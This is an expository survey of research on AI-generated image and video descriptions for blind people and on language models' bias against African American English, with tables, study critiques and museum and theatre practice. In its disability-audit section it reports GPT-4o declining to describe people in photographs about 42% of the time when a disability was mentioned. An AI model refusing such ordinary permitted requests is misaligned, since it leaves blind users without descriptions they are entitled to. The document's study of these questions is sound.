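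The blind and partially sighted participants welcomed AI description if it would make more programmes accessible, but all of them wanted a person to check it. The professional describers consulted for the study agreed, and said the models lacked editorial judgement and emotional nuance. Pavel, Bryant and Eberly (2025), in *Made by People, Described by People*, found similar concerns in interviews with 17 people who produce, write, narrate, mix or check audio description, eight of whom were blind or had low vision. The interviewees thought some automation was useful, but worried about its effect on quality and on efforts to make description more culturally competent. Professionals have jobs to protect, but they also know the work best. The errors that Rios and colleagues counted suggest that their worry about quality is justified.

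*DescribePro* (2025) studied novice and professional describers using a tool that offered them both human and AI drafts. Some participants feared that AI would flatten descriptive styles and lead describers toward the same ideas. Participants also altered more characters in the human drafts than in the AI ones. The AI drafts may have needed less work, but lighter editing would also let more of the model's wording reach listeners.

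### The dispute over neutral description

Describers disagree about whether to leave out interpretation. Supporters of neutral description argue that because a sighted visitor sees a Monet before anyone explains it, a blind visitor should also be able to form an opinion before hearing an interpretation. Cieslik adds that describing only what is visible makes writers notice how they know things. If they can't name the people in a painting, they have to work out which gesture or expression suggests who those people are.

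Critics reply that no description is neutral. M. Leona Godin's *Exploring Alt Text* (2026), an essay by a blind writer, compares two sighted people's accounts of Paul Strand's 1916 photograph *Blind Woman*. Godin's partner saw a slight frown with some anger and longing in it. The artist Finnegan Shannon thought the face looked relaxed and saw no particular emotion. Godin's partner mentioned a mole on the woman's cheek, while Shannon mentioned the wrinkles on her brow and found the sign around her neck, which reads "blind", loud.

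This example supports the critics because even the plain facts depended on who was looking. It also supports the other side because the two accounts conflict only over the woman's expression, which a rule requiring neutrality would leave out. Someone told only that she is angry cannot know that another viewer saw no anger. The critics are right that complete neutrality is impossible, but a describer can still choose how much to interpret.

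The stronger case for interpretation is that a plain list of contents leaves out much of what makes a picture art. *Alt Text Ekphrasis and the Placeholder Nature in the Interpretation of Art* (Seppala, 2026) contrasts alt text with ekphrasis, the literary tradition of describing images in words, which includes atmosphere and cultural references. An essay on the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds (2024) compares alt text for art to literary translation, because both try to stay faithful to a work while changing its form. Alt text that only lists a picture's contents would then be like a translation that conveys only the events of a poem and leaves out most of the poem.

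Shannon and Bojana Coklyat, both artists, teach people to write descriptions this way in a project called Alt Text as Poetry. WritersMosaic's *A man in a hat* quotes one of their examples, in which Madison Zalopany describes a screenshot of herself "being very impressed by my nephew Harry's new hat". Her next sentence reveals that the hat is a green plastic roof from a doll's house. She delays that detail for the joke, and her description relies on knowing Harry. A model given only the screenshot could describe a child with a piece of green plastic on his head, but it couldn't determine that the woman was his aunt or that she was pretending to be impressed.

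People can imagine different things from the same vivid description. In Ruckus' *SPEAKING Bojana Coklyat*, Coklyat, who has low vision, recalls a description of a photograph of Death Valley with an "arc of stars" and gnarled branches. She has never seen the photograph, and she says that ten blind or low-vision people given the same words would each picture something different. If so, thousands of people could share one description and still form different mental images, although they would all depend on the same choice of details.

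### Four descriptions of one portrait

A museum could also offer several descriptions and let visitors choose. Bennett, Lamarca and Dyche (2024), in *Broadening Participation in the Museum Experience Through Interactive Aesthetics*, tried this at the Smithsonian's National Portrait Gallery in 2022. A blind person of colour, a partially blind person of colour and a sighted White woman met a member of the museum's staff to discuss Betsy Graves Reyneau's portrait of George Washington Carver, an African American agricultural scientist, in front of the painting. Each of the three then explained in an interview how a description should be written. At one point a blind participant asked the others to help arrange their head, arms and hands in Carver's pose.

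The team turned the session into four recordings. One was a standard description by the museum professional, who had listened to the discussion, and the other three each drew on one participant's interview. They then invited 98 people, most of them blind or partially blind, to choose a description online and listen to it while viewing the portrait. Of the 62 who answered, 22 asked the researchers to choose for them. The other 40 chose as follows:

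| Description written with or by | Listeners |
|---|---|
| Blind man of colour | 18 |
| Partially blind woman of colour | 11 |
| White woman on the museum's staff, with input from the group | 11 |
| Sighted White woman | 0 |

Of the 40 visitors, 29 chose a description other than the museum professional's, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that visitors prefer culturally diverse perspectives. But three of the four options were alternatives to the professional's, so random choices would have produced about 30. It is more striking that nobody chose the sighted White woman's description. If all four had been equally appealing, the chance of this would have been about one in 100,000.

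Even this result concerns only the labels, because people chose before hearing anything and the survey didn't let them try a second version to compare. It shows that they were interested in whose perspective they would hear, but not that they found it more useful once they had heard it. One researcher also wrote all three of the participants' descriptions from notes, so the participants' voices had already been edited.

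The comments give some support to each side of the dispute. One sighted listener liked hearing Carver compared to a grandfather caring for his grandchildren, because it "put words to the feeling of the painting". But the partially blind woman who helped create one of the descriptions wanted only objective information, so she could work out the meaning herself.

### Letting the listener choose

If blind people disagree about interpretation, software could let each of them decide. *ViDscribe* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that uses Gemini 3 Pro to describe any YouTube video. Users can set how often descriptions come, how long they are, what they emphasise and whether they are objective or subjective. They can also type their own instructions or stop to ask questions about what is on screen.

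Eight blind people each used a video description tool for at least five days, with videos they picked themselves. They changed the settings for 51 of their 81 videos, choosing objective descriptions for 37 of those (72.5%) and subjective descriptions for the other 14.

These figures probably overstate the preference for objective description. Objective description was the default, and the published totals assign all 51 videos to one of the two options, so someone who only shortened the descriptions would count as having chosen objective ones. People chose subjective narration more often where mood matters, for 5 of 14 film and animation videos and 3 of 5 entertainment videos. The researchers saw no clear change in this choice over the week, which suggests that it depended on the person and the video.

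Participants rated customised descriptions higher than the default ones for enjoyment (3.97 against 3.45 out of 5) and immersion (4.06 against 3.72). The sample was too small for significance tests, and people may have put more effort into videos they expected to like. The ratings also combine all the settings, so they don't isolate the effect of subjective narration. One participant found the subjective description of a *Kill Bill* trailer too subjective. Over the week, the average description length participants chose fell from 47.7 words to 33.3, and some complained of "AI fluff" in longer descriptions.

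The switch lets listeners choose how much interpretation they hear. Everyone who asks for a subjective account of the same trailer gets Gemini's interpretation, though they can steer it with typed instructions. The Smithsonian team offered less control over style, but each of its versions drew on what a particular person had noticed about Carver's portrait.

### A plain description or none

Without AI, most pictures online would have no description. In *What automated image descriptions cost, at 5,000 objects and at 500,000*, Monk (2026) reports that most online museum collections have no alt text, so a blind visitor hears "Untitled" or nothing. Describing the 5,228 objects in Turin took about four hours of rented computer time and cost roughly fifty cents. Television has similar gaps, as RNIB found in November 2023 when it checked 2,265 programmes on 28 of Britain's free channels and only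 33% had audio description.

If an image had no description before, giving it a plain one doesn't homogenise anything. The American Foundation for the Blind accepts that a vague description is better than none for someone trying to browse a website, but warns that descriptions written without context or a sense of the audience can do more harm than good.

Accuracy matters more than voice in these descriptions. A sighted visitor who reads that Monet's woman has her back to us can look at the painting and see that she doesn't. Fakewhale points out that a blind visitor may have only the text, and could remember and discuss a picture that doesn't exist. Cheema and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted longer descriptions whether or not they were accurate, so adding detail to a wrong description could make it more convincing. In a film, one misidentified character may confuse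 every scene that follows.

The case for AI is much weaker where it would replace a good human describer. Judging by the films Rios and colleagues studied, AI would cost less but give audiences more errors and vaguer language. Museums can avoid this by using AI only where no description exists, as Cleveland does by preventing AI text from overwriting a person's. But once every image has some description, a museum may find it harder to justify paying for better ones.

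A plain description can also help people write a better one. Godin attended a workshop where her group had to describe one of William Henry Fox Talbot's photographs from the 1840s, and her two sighted companions didn't know how to begin. She photographed the print with her phone and read out an AI description of two shelves of porcelain. The others immediately started correcting it and adding detail. One of them thought the picture was an advertisement, but Godin, who couldn't see it, knew enough about early photography to argue that Talbot had simply been experimenting with a camera.

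## Race, gender and disability in descriptions of people

Even a describer who avoids interpretation has to decide what to call the people in a picture. Suppose a photograph shows two people repairing a bicycle. One has pale skin and long grey hair. The other has light brown skin and cropped hair, and uses a wheelchair. These invented descriptions follow three different rules:

| Rule | Description |
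|---|---|
| Name any identity that stands out | A woman and an Indian man in a wheelchair repair a bicycle. |
| Leave identity out | Two people repair a bicycle. |
| Describe everyone's visible features | A person with pale skin and long grey hair repairs a bicycle with a person who has light brown skin and cropped hair and uses a wheelchair. |

Suppose the person in the wheelchair is Ana, a Mexican woman. The first description gets her gender and ethnicity wrong. It also mentions ethnicity only for her, so listeners will probably assume the other person is white, as if white were the norm. The second contains no mistakes, but a blind wheelchair user would never learn from it that the picture included another wheelchair user. The third is accurate but long, and listeners still have to guess Ana's background.

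The first description misidentifies Ana, and the second omits her identity. A description can also stereotype her, for instance by calling her "inspiring" because she can fix a bicycle. Preventing one of these failures can cause another, since the surest way to avoid misidentifying Ana is to say nothing about who she is.

### Rules for writers and for software

The National Gallery of Art tells its human writers to describe skin colour instead of race, and to do so for every person in a picture. One statement can cover everyone if their skin is similar. Writers must never compare brown skin to food. The gallery's *Open Call Artwork Inspiration* describes an angel and a young man in one painting as each having "pale skin", and its *collection highlights* describes four people "with black skin" in a narrow boat. Because the rule covers everyone, listeners don't have to infer that someone is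 white when a description doesn't mention skin colour.

The gallery allows exceptions, especially for black-and-white photographs. Its examples include Roy DeCarava's photograph of a Mississippi freedom marcher and Augustus Saint-Gaudens's memorial to a Black regiment of the American Civil War. The gallery doesn't explain these choices, but neither work shows skin in its natural colour, and race is central to the subject of each. The gallery lets writers use "man" or "woman" but prefers "person" where possible. When someone's gender is ambiguous, it asks writers to explain what makes it unclear or avoid assigning one.

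According to Padilla's *Behind the Image*, writers at the Amon Carter Museum of American Art in Texas name a person's race or gender only if they know it or have clearly verified it. Otherwise they use words like "adult" and "child", and mention skin tone only if it matters to the image. One of the museum's publicity photographs shows a child painting on a man's lap. The alt text calls them a child and a man because staff didn't know whether they were father and daughter.

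This rule would let a describer call Ana a Mexican woman after asking her. It is harder to apply to historical pictures, where a museum may know a lot about a general and nothing about his servant. It also leaves describers to decide when skin tone matters, and they may notice it more easily in people who don't look like them.

Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, compared the practices of two other museums with Facebook's automatic alt text. The museums had published their guidelines. Facebook had not, so Hanley and colleagues pieced its policy together from a company research paper, public statements and news reports, without testing the software itself. When Facebook launched the tool in 2016, it chose what the descriptions could mention in several steps:

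1. Thirty people looked through photographs from a random collection of 200,000 and picked three to ten prominent things in each.
2. Facebook kept the 200 most frequent as candidates.
3. It removed 103 of these because people might dispute their definition or because software would struggle to recognise them. The removed terms included gender and words such as "young" and "happy".
4. The tool mentioned one of the remaining 97 only if it was at least about 80% confident, or up to 98% for a few sensitive terms.

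A Facebook representative said that the tool would need much higher confidence to mention race than to mention other details. A high threshold reduces wrong identifications because the tool leaves more out, but it may leave out some groups more often than others if the software recognises them less reliably. Its descriptions were also very bare. When an artist ran the tool on a photograph of President Kennedy in Dallas moments before his assassination, it returned "Ten people, car."

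Removing gender words left some clues to gender, because "beard" and "jewelry" stayed on the list. A listener could guess the gender of someone in the photograph from those words without knowing how that person identified.

Other companies had made different choices by 2021. Google's image-labelling service replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in 2020. Microsoft's captions seemed to include gender only in some cases, and Amazon's service still predicted whether a face was male or female. These policies may have changed since.

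### What screen reader users want to know

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen reader users who rely on image descriptions and have reason to worry about how describers would label them. Seventeen were people of colour and 11 were transgender, non-binary or agender, including three who belonged to both groups.

Nineteen participants knew that other people had misrepresented them. This had seriously affected nine of the 11 transgender, non-binary and agender participants, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. Some of the mistakes came from other blind people. Sophie, who is Indian, said blind acquaintances had assumed she was white because of how she talked, so leaving race out of a description doesn't stop listeners from assuming one.

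If a describer couldn't confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 thought that concrete details such as skin tone were more appropriate than labels such as race. They wanted describers who could ask to use the person's own words. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photograph whose caption could begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person" if the person uses those terms, or "a person with darker skin" if the describer doesn't know. For friends, the name "Leila" might be enough.

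Describing people by their visible features also causes problems. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" could mean to someone who has never perceived colour. Others worried that ranking people as light or dark would reinforce prejudice against darker skin. Two participants thought sighted describers should share any assumptions they had made about someone's identity, because leaving them out withheld information from blind people.

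The participants wanted to know more about other people's appearance than they usually revealed about their own. Of the 22 who posted photographs at least monthly, only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities to people they knew, and most of the others assumed their friends already knew. But 19 wanted this information about others when a conversation concerned identity, and many also wanted to know who appeared in the media. Sophie once heard a colleague complain that she earned less than a man, and only then learned that the colleague was a Black woman. Sophie said they might have talked about such things sooner if she had known.

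Several participants nevertheless opposed including appearance in every description. A sighted person looking at a photograph may notice a bracelet first, but someone listening to a description that begins with race has to think about race first.

They were more divided about letting AI describe people's appearance:

- Six wanted companies to release such descriptions and improve them over time.
- Nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with the risk of harm.
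- Ten doubted that AI should do this at all.

Some participants had already seen software misdescribe people. Microsoft's Seeing AI app, which sometimes guessed age and gender, had called one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, both a 35-year-old woman and a 50-year-old man. Nearly all participants wanted the people in photographs to control how software described them.

Bennett and colleagues recruited through activist groups, so these participants had probably thought more about identity and AI than most blind people have. Their strong agreement on visible features might not hold among blind people generally. The split over AI may also have changed, because the tools participants knew in 2021 were much less capable than today's.

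### Erasure and over-exposure in the theatre

Theatre describers face the same choices, but the person they describe may meet the audience afterwards. In Britain, they usually describe the characters in an audio introduction, a 10- to 15-minute recording that listeners hear before the play. For *Describing Diversity*, Hutchinson, Thompson and Cock (2020) reviewed 26 of these introductions from the archive of VocalEyes, a British charity that provides audio description.

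The introductions never mentioned skin colour when the whole cast was white, but one referred to "an all-Black cast". In mixed casts, describers nearly always indicated when someone was Black but often didn't when someone was white. They used many different adjectives for white skin and far fewer for Black skin and hair. Some descriptions of disability treated ordinary competence as a surprise. In "though his hands move very efficiently as he operates a Braille machine", the word "though" suggests that the describer expected him to be clumsy.

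Hutchinson and colleagues also surveyed 219 blind people, describers and theatre professionals, and interviewed 22 in depth. Most thought describers should mention personal characteristics when relevant, but people disagreed about what made a characteristic relevant. Theatre professionals were less likely than the other two groups to think that casting decisions did. They argued that if a company casts a wheelchair user in a role unrelated to disability, mentioning the wheelchair draws attention to something the production treats as unremarkable.

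The opposing argument is that sighted people can see the wheelchair whether or not the company wants them to think about it. Blind people may hear the wheels and wonder what the sound is. They also have as much right as anyone to know whether a theatre casts disabled actors. This is the better argument, since the purpose of description is to give blind people the information the rest of the audience has. A brief mention would do that without making the wheelchair the character's main feature.

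Vague descriptions can also make listeners pay more attention to identity. One listener heard so much about a character's clothes that they began to wonder whether the character was trans, and never found out.

Fryer writes in *Erasure or over-exposure?* that describers who say nothing about difference erase it, while those who dwell on it expose performers to stigma. She argues that avoiding both is hard because human vision is built to pick out differences and language can exaggerate them. Citing the psychologist Lerita Coleman, she also contrasts "X is a redhead", which puts a person in a category, with "X has red hair", which gives one fact about them. This supports the National Gallery's preference for describing features rather than applying labels.

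Fryer's main remedy is to involve the people being described. Actors can fill in a questionnaire about their character's appearance, ethnicity and pronouns, or record a description themselves. Ebony Rose Dark, a visually impaired drag performer, mentions "big red lips and swinging hips", a phrase that could sound quite different coming from a stranger. Hannah Thompson and her two co-authors on *Describing Diversity* tried the questionnaire on themselves, and Fryer turned their answers into descriptions. Thompson's includes the detail that she never wears make-up "except for lipstick for weddings, funerals and job interviews". No person or model could learn that from a photograph, and including it preserves some of Thompson's voice as well as her appearance.

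Fryer doesn't test whether audiences prefer such descriptions. The method also works only when someone can ask the subject. When no one can, she suggests recruiting a wider range of describers. VocalEyes' describers were mostly white and non-disabled, and often much older than the actors.

### Which identities models mention

Models also mention some groups' identities more than others'. For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs of people from Google Images, split evenly by gender and across five racial groups and seven occupations. Six systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Midjourney, each described every photograph 16 times, giving 11,200 descriptions per system. The researchers then looked for marked words, which a system used significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (white people for race, men for gender).

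The word "Asian" was among the top marked words for Asian people in four of the six systems. "White" was not on any system's list of the words most typical of descriptions of white people, which included words like "pasta", "wig" and "crossed". The systems' descriptions therefore followed the same pattern as those of the theatre describers, who usually named race only when someone wasn't white. GPT-4o's lists contain no racial labels for any group, so it may have avoided this imbalance by mentioning race less.

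Some of the words describe things a photograph can't show. For Middle Eastern people, several systems favoured "cultural", and two favoured "modesty". Gemini's list included "quiet", "unwavering", "gaze" and "testament", which sound like a model's default literary style applied to one group in particular. Midjourney associated Black people with "colorism", a word for prejudice based on skin tone.

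Other marked words may simply describe the photographs. "Hijab" was typical of descriptions of Middle Eastern people in all six systems, but an image search for a Middle Eastern nurse may return many women wearing one. "Laptop" and "desk" were typical for Asian people, probably because of the stock photographs Google found. Gemini's marked words also include the surnames of famous basketball players.

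The gender results are harder to explain this way. Some systems used "doctor" more for men and "nurse" more for women, although the collection had 50 doctors and 50 nurses of each gender. The photographs could still have differed in how clearly they showed the person's job. To separate the systems' tendencies from the effects of such differences, researchers would need images that differ only in the person's race or gender. Huang and colleagues didn't test a remedy.

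### Guessing gender when the picture doesn't show it

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested what models do when a picture doesn't show a worker's gender. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing workers with hidden or missing faces, and a human reviewer discarded any with visible signs of gender. They gave the rest to four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers).

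When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male. The results changed when the researchers told the models to guess "male" or "female":

| Occupation | Women's share of US workers | Pictures called male, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 100% |
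| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

These models usually treated a person of unknown gender as male, even in jobs done mostly by women, such as hairdressing. This means they were not merely repeating stereotypes about jobs. When asked to explain its reasoning, one model wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then guessed that the florist was male.

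The forced guess is an artificial test, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues present it as one. But a blind person using an interactive description tool might well ask whether the person in a picture is a man or a woman. These models would often answer "a man" without any evidence, whereas a describer following the National Gallery's guide would explain why it isn't possible to tell from the picture.

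The researchers also looked inside the models. A model divides a picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. At each layer, the researchers found the 20 closest words to a patch from a balanced list of male and female terms, then calculated

score = (female words − male words) / 20

A patch with 13 female words and seven male words as neighbours would score 0.3. For pictures of florists and hairdressers, the average score of the strongest patches leaned female in the middle layers, then dropped sharply near the end, and the models usually answered "male". The researchers never found a male lean that ended in a female answer. The late drop was milder in the one base model they examined, so assistant training probably strengthened the pattern but didn't create it.

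Clothing also affected the scores. A pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's male lean, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female lean compared with blue scrubs. Describing clothes instead of gender may therefore still suggest a gender, as "beard" and "jewelry" could on Facebook.

A patch can be close to a female word without influencing the answer, so the researchers tested for influence by adding a "female" direction to the numbers in the middle layers. This changed male guesses to female ones, while a random change of the same size did not. The result is evidence of what causes the guesses, but adding the direction wouldn't fix them, because it would only replace one unsupported guess with another.

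### What happens when the prompt mentions a disability

In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) mainly study stereotyped detail. They gave 15 models 200 realistic synthetic images of people at work and in everyday life. Each model described the person in each image first with no mention of disability, then nine more times, each time "considering they may have" a different kind of disability. The picture stayed the same, so any new claim about the person's abilities or feelings came from the prompt.

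In the researchers' example, a neutral description has someone working at a computer in a tidy office. When the prompt mentions mental health, the person seems "withdrawn and tense", and the lighting may reflect emotional strain.

Another model compared each pair of descriptions and flagged inferences that the neutral version didn't support. The researchers then repeated the test with an extra instruction to be factual and neutral and to avoid assumptions, stereotypes and character judgements. These are the shares of descriptions with unsupported inferences for six of the models:

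| Model | Disability mentioned | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 36.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 1.3% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 31.9% |

GPT-4o's figure was low, but it also fully or partly declined to describe the person about 42% of the time when the prompt mentioned a disability, and the extra instruction barely changed that rate. A blind person who told GPT-4o that a friend in a photograph might have a disability could get no description at all instead of a stereotyped one.

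Openly stereotyped language was much rarer than speculation. At most about 10% of any model's answers called someone brave or inspiring because of a disability, and at most about 14% were pitying. The extra instruction almost eliminated both. Unsupported inferences were most common for white men and least common for Black women, so this form of stereotyping didn't mostly affect the groups that are usually stereotyped.

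The model that judged the descriptions was not given the images. It could detect added details but not check whether they were visible in the picture, so it may have counted some accurate ones as speculation. Two people checked 120 of the descriptions, all involving visual impairment. They disagreed on 15 before settling their differences, and the model's judgments mostly matched theirs. This is reasonable support for the method, though it covers only one of the nine kinds of disability.

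Panda and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with preference tuning. They used 1,045 photographs, each showing one person, and generated a neutral description and a disability-related one for each. Whenever the judge flagged the second, they trained the model to prefer the first. In the two small models they tested, this reduced unsupported inferences more than the extra instruction did and removed the stereotyped and pitying language entirely.

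Training a model to prefer descriptions that never mention disability could also teach it to leave disability out when it is plainly visible. The audit introduced disability only through the prompt and didn't test pictures that showed a cane, a hearing aid or a wheelchair, so its results don't show whether the retrained models would still mention one.

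## Dialect and culture in the writer's own words

People's writing also carries signs of where they come from, and a model can remove those signs without mentioning race or nationality. Suppose someone types "But I ain't doing no dishes" and means to continue with "Imma stay in my room". If an assistant suggests "I'm going to stay in my room" instead, the meaning is the same, but the second half of the sentence sounds like someone else wrote it.

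The example comes from a real tweet in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The paper tests whether models favour Standard American English (SAE), the variety American schools teach, over African American English (AAE). AAE has more than 30 million speakers and its own consistent grammar. The "ain't" and "no" in the tweet follow a rule called negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation, as in Spanish.

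### How models continue a sentence in AAE

The researchers started with tweets that an earlier project had linked to African American users through their locations and online networks. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 of these tweets into Standard American English and then back into African American English (AAE), so they could check whether the meaning had survived. Three native speakers of AAE reviewed 2,000 of the resulting sets, and all three agreed on whether the meanings matched in 91.3% of them.

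The researchers then split each tweet and its SAE version into a beginning and an ending, and measured how much probability a model gave to each ending. For an AAE beginning, the score is

m(AAE) = log P(AAE ending | AAE beginning) − log P(SAE ending | AAE beginning)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model gives "Imma stay in my room" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the SAE ending 1 in 1,000, the score is log(0.1), or about −2.3. The minus sign means the SAE ending is more likely. The researchers calculated a corresponding score for SAE beginnings, m(SAE), and averaged m(SAE) − m(AAE) over all the tweets. The average is zero if the model favours matching endings equally in both dialects, and positive if it favours them more strongly in SAE.

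All six models in the study, open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, gave the SAE endings higher probability on average, even after an AAE beginning. The researchers also showed the models both endings and asked which continued the text better.

| Model | Chose the AAE ending after an SAE beginning | Chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 33.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 50.6% | 50.5% |
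| Llama 3.1 | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Phi-4 | 20.9% | 40.1% |
| Phi-3 | 20.1% | 30.4% |

Most of the models adjusted to the writer. Phi-4, for example, chose the AAE ending nearly twice as often after an AAE beginning. But four of the six still chose the SAE ending more than half the time. These shares also depend on where the researchers cut the sentences. When they cut each one in the middle, Phi-4's figure rose from 40% to 60%. They attribute the rise to clumsy joins that made the mismatched endings ungrammatical, and they treat the probability scores as their main evidence because those changed little.

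The probability scores have a different weakness, because they may partly reflect a preference for machine-written prose over tweets in general, rather than for SAE over AAE. Gemini wrote the SAE versions, and one model's prose tends to be easy for another model to predict, while real tweets are full of unusual spellings. Comparing Gemini's SAE with AAE also written by Gemini would have helped to separate the two preferences.

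This problem affects the results for particular features of AAE less, because every tweet was compared with a Gemini translation. Sentence patterns, especially negative concord, triggered the strongest preference for SAE in all six models. Words before the verb, as in "she done finished", had a fairly strong effect, while auxiliaries such as "finna" (about to) and the habitual "be" of "he be working" (he works regularly) had weaker ones. The tweet about the dishes begins with the construction that triggered the strongest preference.

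### Steering a model toward the dialect

The researchers' remedy is activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes and needs no further training. Marin-Llobet and colleagues did something similar when they added a "female" direction to models' middle layers. Steering toward AAE works in four steps:

1. Run 7,000 matched beginnings through the model, and record the numbers that each layer holds for the last word.
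2. Subtract the SAE numbers from the AAE numbers and average the differences. This gives each layer a direction that points from SAE toward AAE.
3. Scramble the model's representation of the AAE features, then restore it one layer at a time. Keep the four layers where restoring it does most to raise the AAE ending's probability relative to the SAE one.
4. While the model writes, add a multiple of the direction to the numbers in those four layers.

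In symbols, the last step is

h′ = h + β · w · v

where h is a layer's original state, v is its dialect direction, w is larger for layers that mattered more in step 3, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers compared steering with LoRA fine-tuning, a cheap form of extra training, on 2,000 new pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning.

| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
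|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |

Steering raised the figure by 18 to 24 points, about twice the gain from fine-tuning, while the models' choices after SAE beginnings changed by no more than three points. The comparison across each row is sound, but the starting figures are puzzling. Gemma 3 chose AAE endings 63.4% of the time in the first test and 42.9% in this one. The two tests used different samples of tweets, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

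Prompting did worse than steering on every measure of bias. One of the two prompts had little chance of working because it told the model to ignore dialect and judge only by meaning, which doesn't encourage it to match the writer. The other prompt was a fairer test because it included four worked examples of matching.

The most useful evidence for writers comes from a blind comparison in which three AAE speakers on the research team judged 200 continuations. They found the steered version a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the unsteered version better 9.8% of the time. They also marked 35.2% of the unsteered continuations and 5.1% of the steered ones as exaggerated, so the unsteered models sometimes overdid the dialect as well as dropping it.

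The study used tweets, which are short and informal, and didn't test how models edit a finished letter or story. The leading commercial models may behave differently from the six in the study. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so someone using ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it, although the companies could. Because the direction is an average over thousands of tweets, it can move a model toward typical AAE but not toward one person's way of speaking it.

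### How Black users experience correction and imitation

For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used writing software. Each person spent three minutes typing gossip in Google Docs as if to a best friend. The researchers discussed Google Docs' corrections with them, then asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular.

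Participants found corrections hurtful as well as inconvenient. Several described seeing a red line under their own names or other names common among Black Americans. One said she hated the line and felt self-conscious about using words it marked. Another objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". A third worried that children would think the software's English was the only proper way to speak.

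Many of these complaints concern spellcheckers and autocorrect, which are older and simpler than language models. A spellchecker's red underline leaves the word in place and can be ignored, but a model that rewrites a whole paragraph can replace the word without marking the change.

Imitation could also offend. One participant had written that a rapper's family was "being a lil sus about the whole thing". ChatGPT's continuation had the family "acting all sketchy" and called the story a "rollercoaster of crazy". One person gave the imitation she received an "A for effort", while another called hers "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the dialogue in films from the 1970s. Yet some participants wanted software that could converse in AAE without stereotypes. The researchers recruited partly through the lead author's own social networks, and most participants were under 35 with a degree,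 so the interviews can't establish how common each reaction is.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which dialect they would want a language model to use in seven situations. The choices included always Standard American English (SAE), always African American English (AAE), automatic matching, and a setting users could switch themselves. Most answers favoured either SAE or the switch. People leaned toward SAE in formal settings, particularly email, and were more willing to let a model detect and match their dialect in text messages.

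The researchers then had 228 Black Americans rate continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing who or what had produced them. The scale runs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for the interviews:

| Source of the continuation | Contains AAE features | Sounds like a Black American | Sounds like mockery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 |
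| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' African American English (AAE) was about as authentic as the real speech. The figures could instead mean that the models overdid it, since real speakers don't put a dialect feature in every clause, and the researchers acknowledge that some AAE speakers might find so many features excessive. For the tweets, Llama 3's mockery rating was 0.14, significantly higher than the −0.79 for the human originals. Individual outputs could be worse than the average. For example, one Mixtral continuation spelled out an accent ("ah wuz livin' in dat kinda environment"), and an annotator strongly agreed that it sounded like mockery.

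Each prompt included samples of real AAE. Without samples, the models often refused or gave answers that didn't fit the conversation. Models have similar problems with other varieties of English. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 had to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The model exaggerated the variety's features and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which is a separate language.

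Annotators also slightly agreed that standard English from public radio interviews sounded like something a Black American might say. Many Black Americans use both standard English and African American English (AAE), so a model that switched to AAE because it knew a user's race would often choose the wrong one.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether a model can shift people's writing toward another country's habits. They recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each person wrote four short pieces in English, for 472 in total. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave.

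GPT-4o made suggestions to 65 of the writers, chosen at random. Whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, up to ten suggested words appeared in grey, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. In the average essay, Indian writers accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw and Americans accepted 19%. The model supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indian writers' finished essays and 42% in the Americans'.

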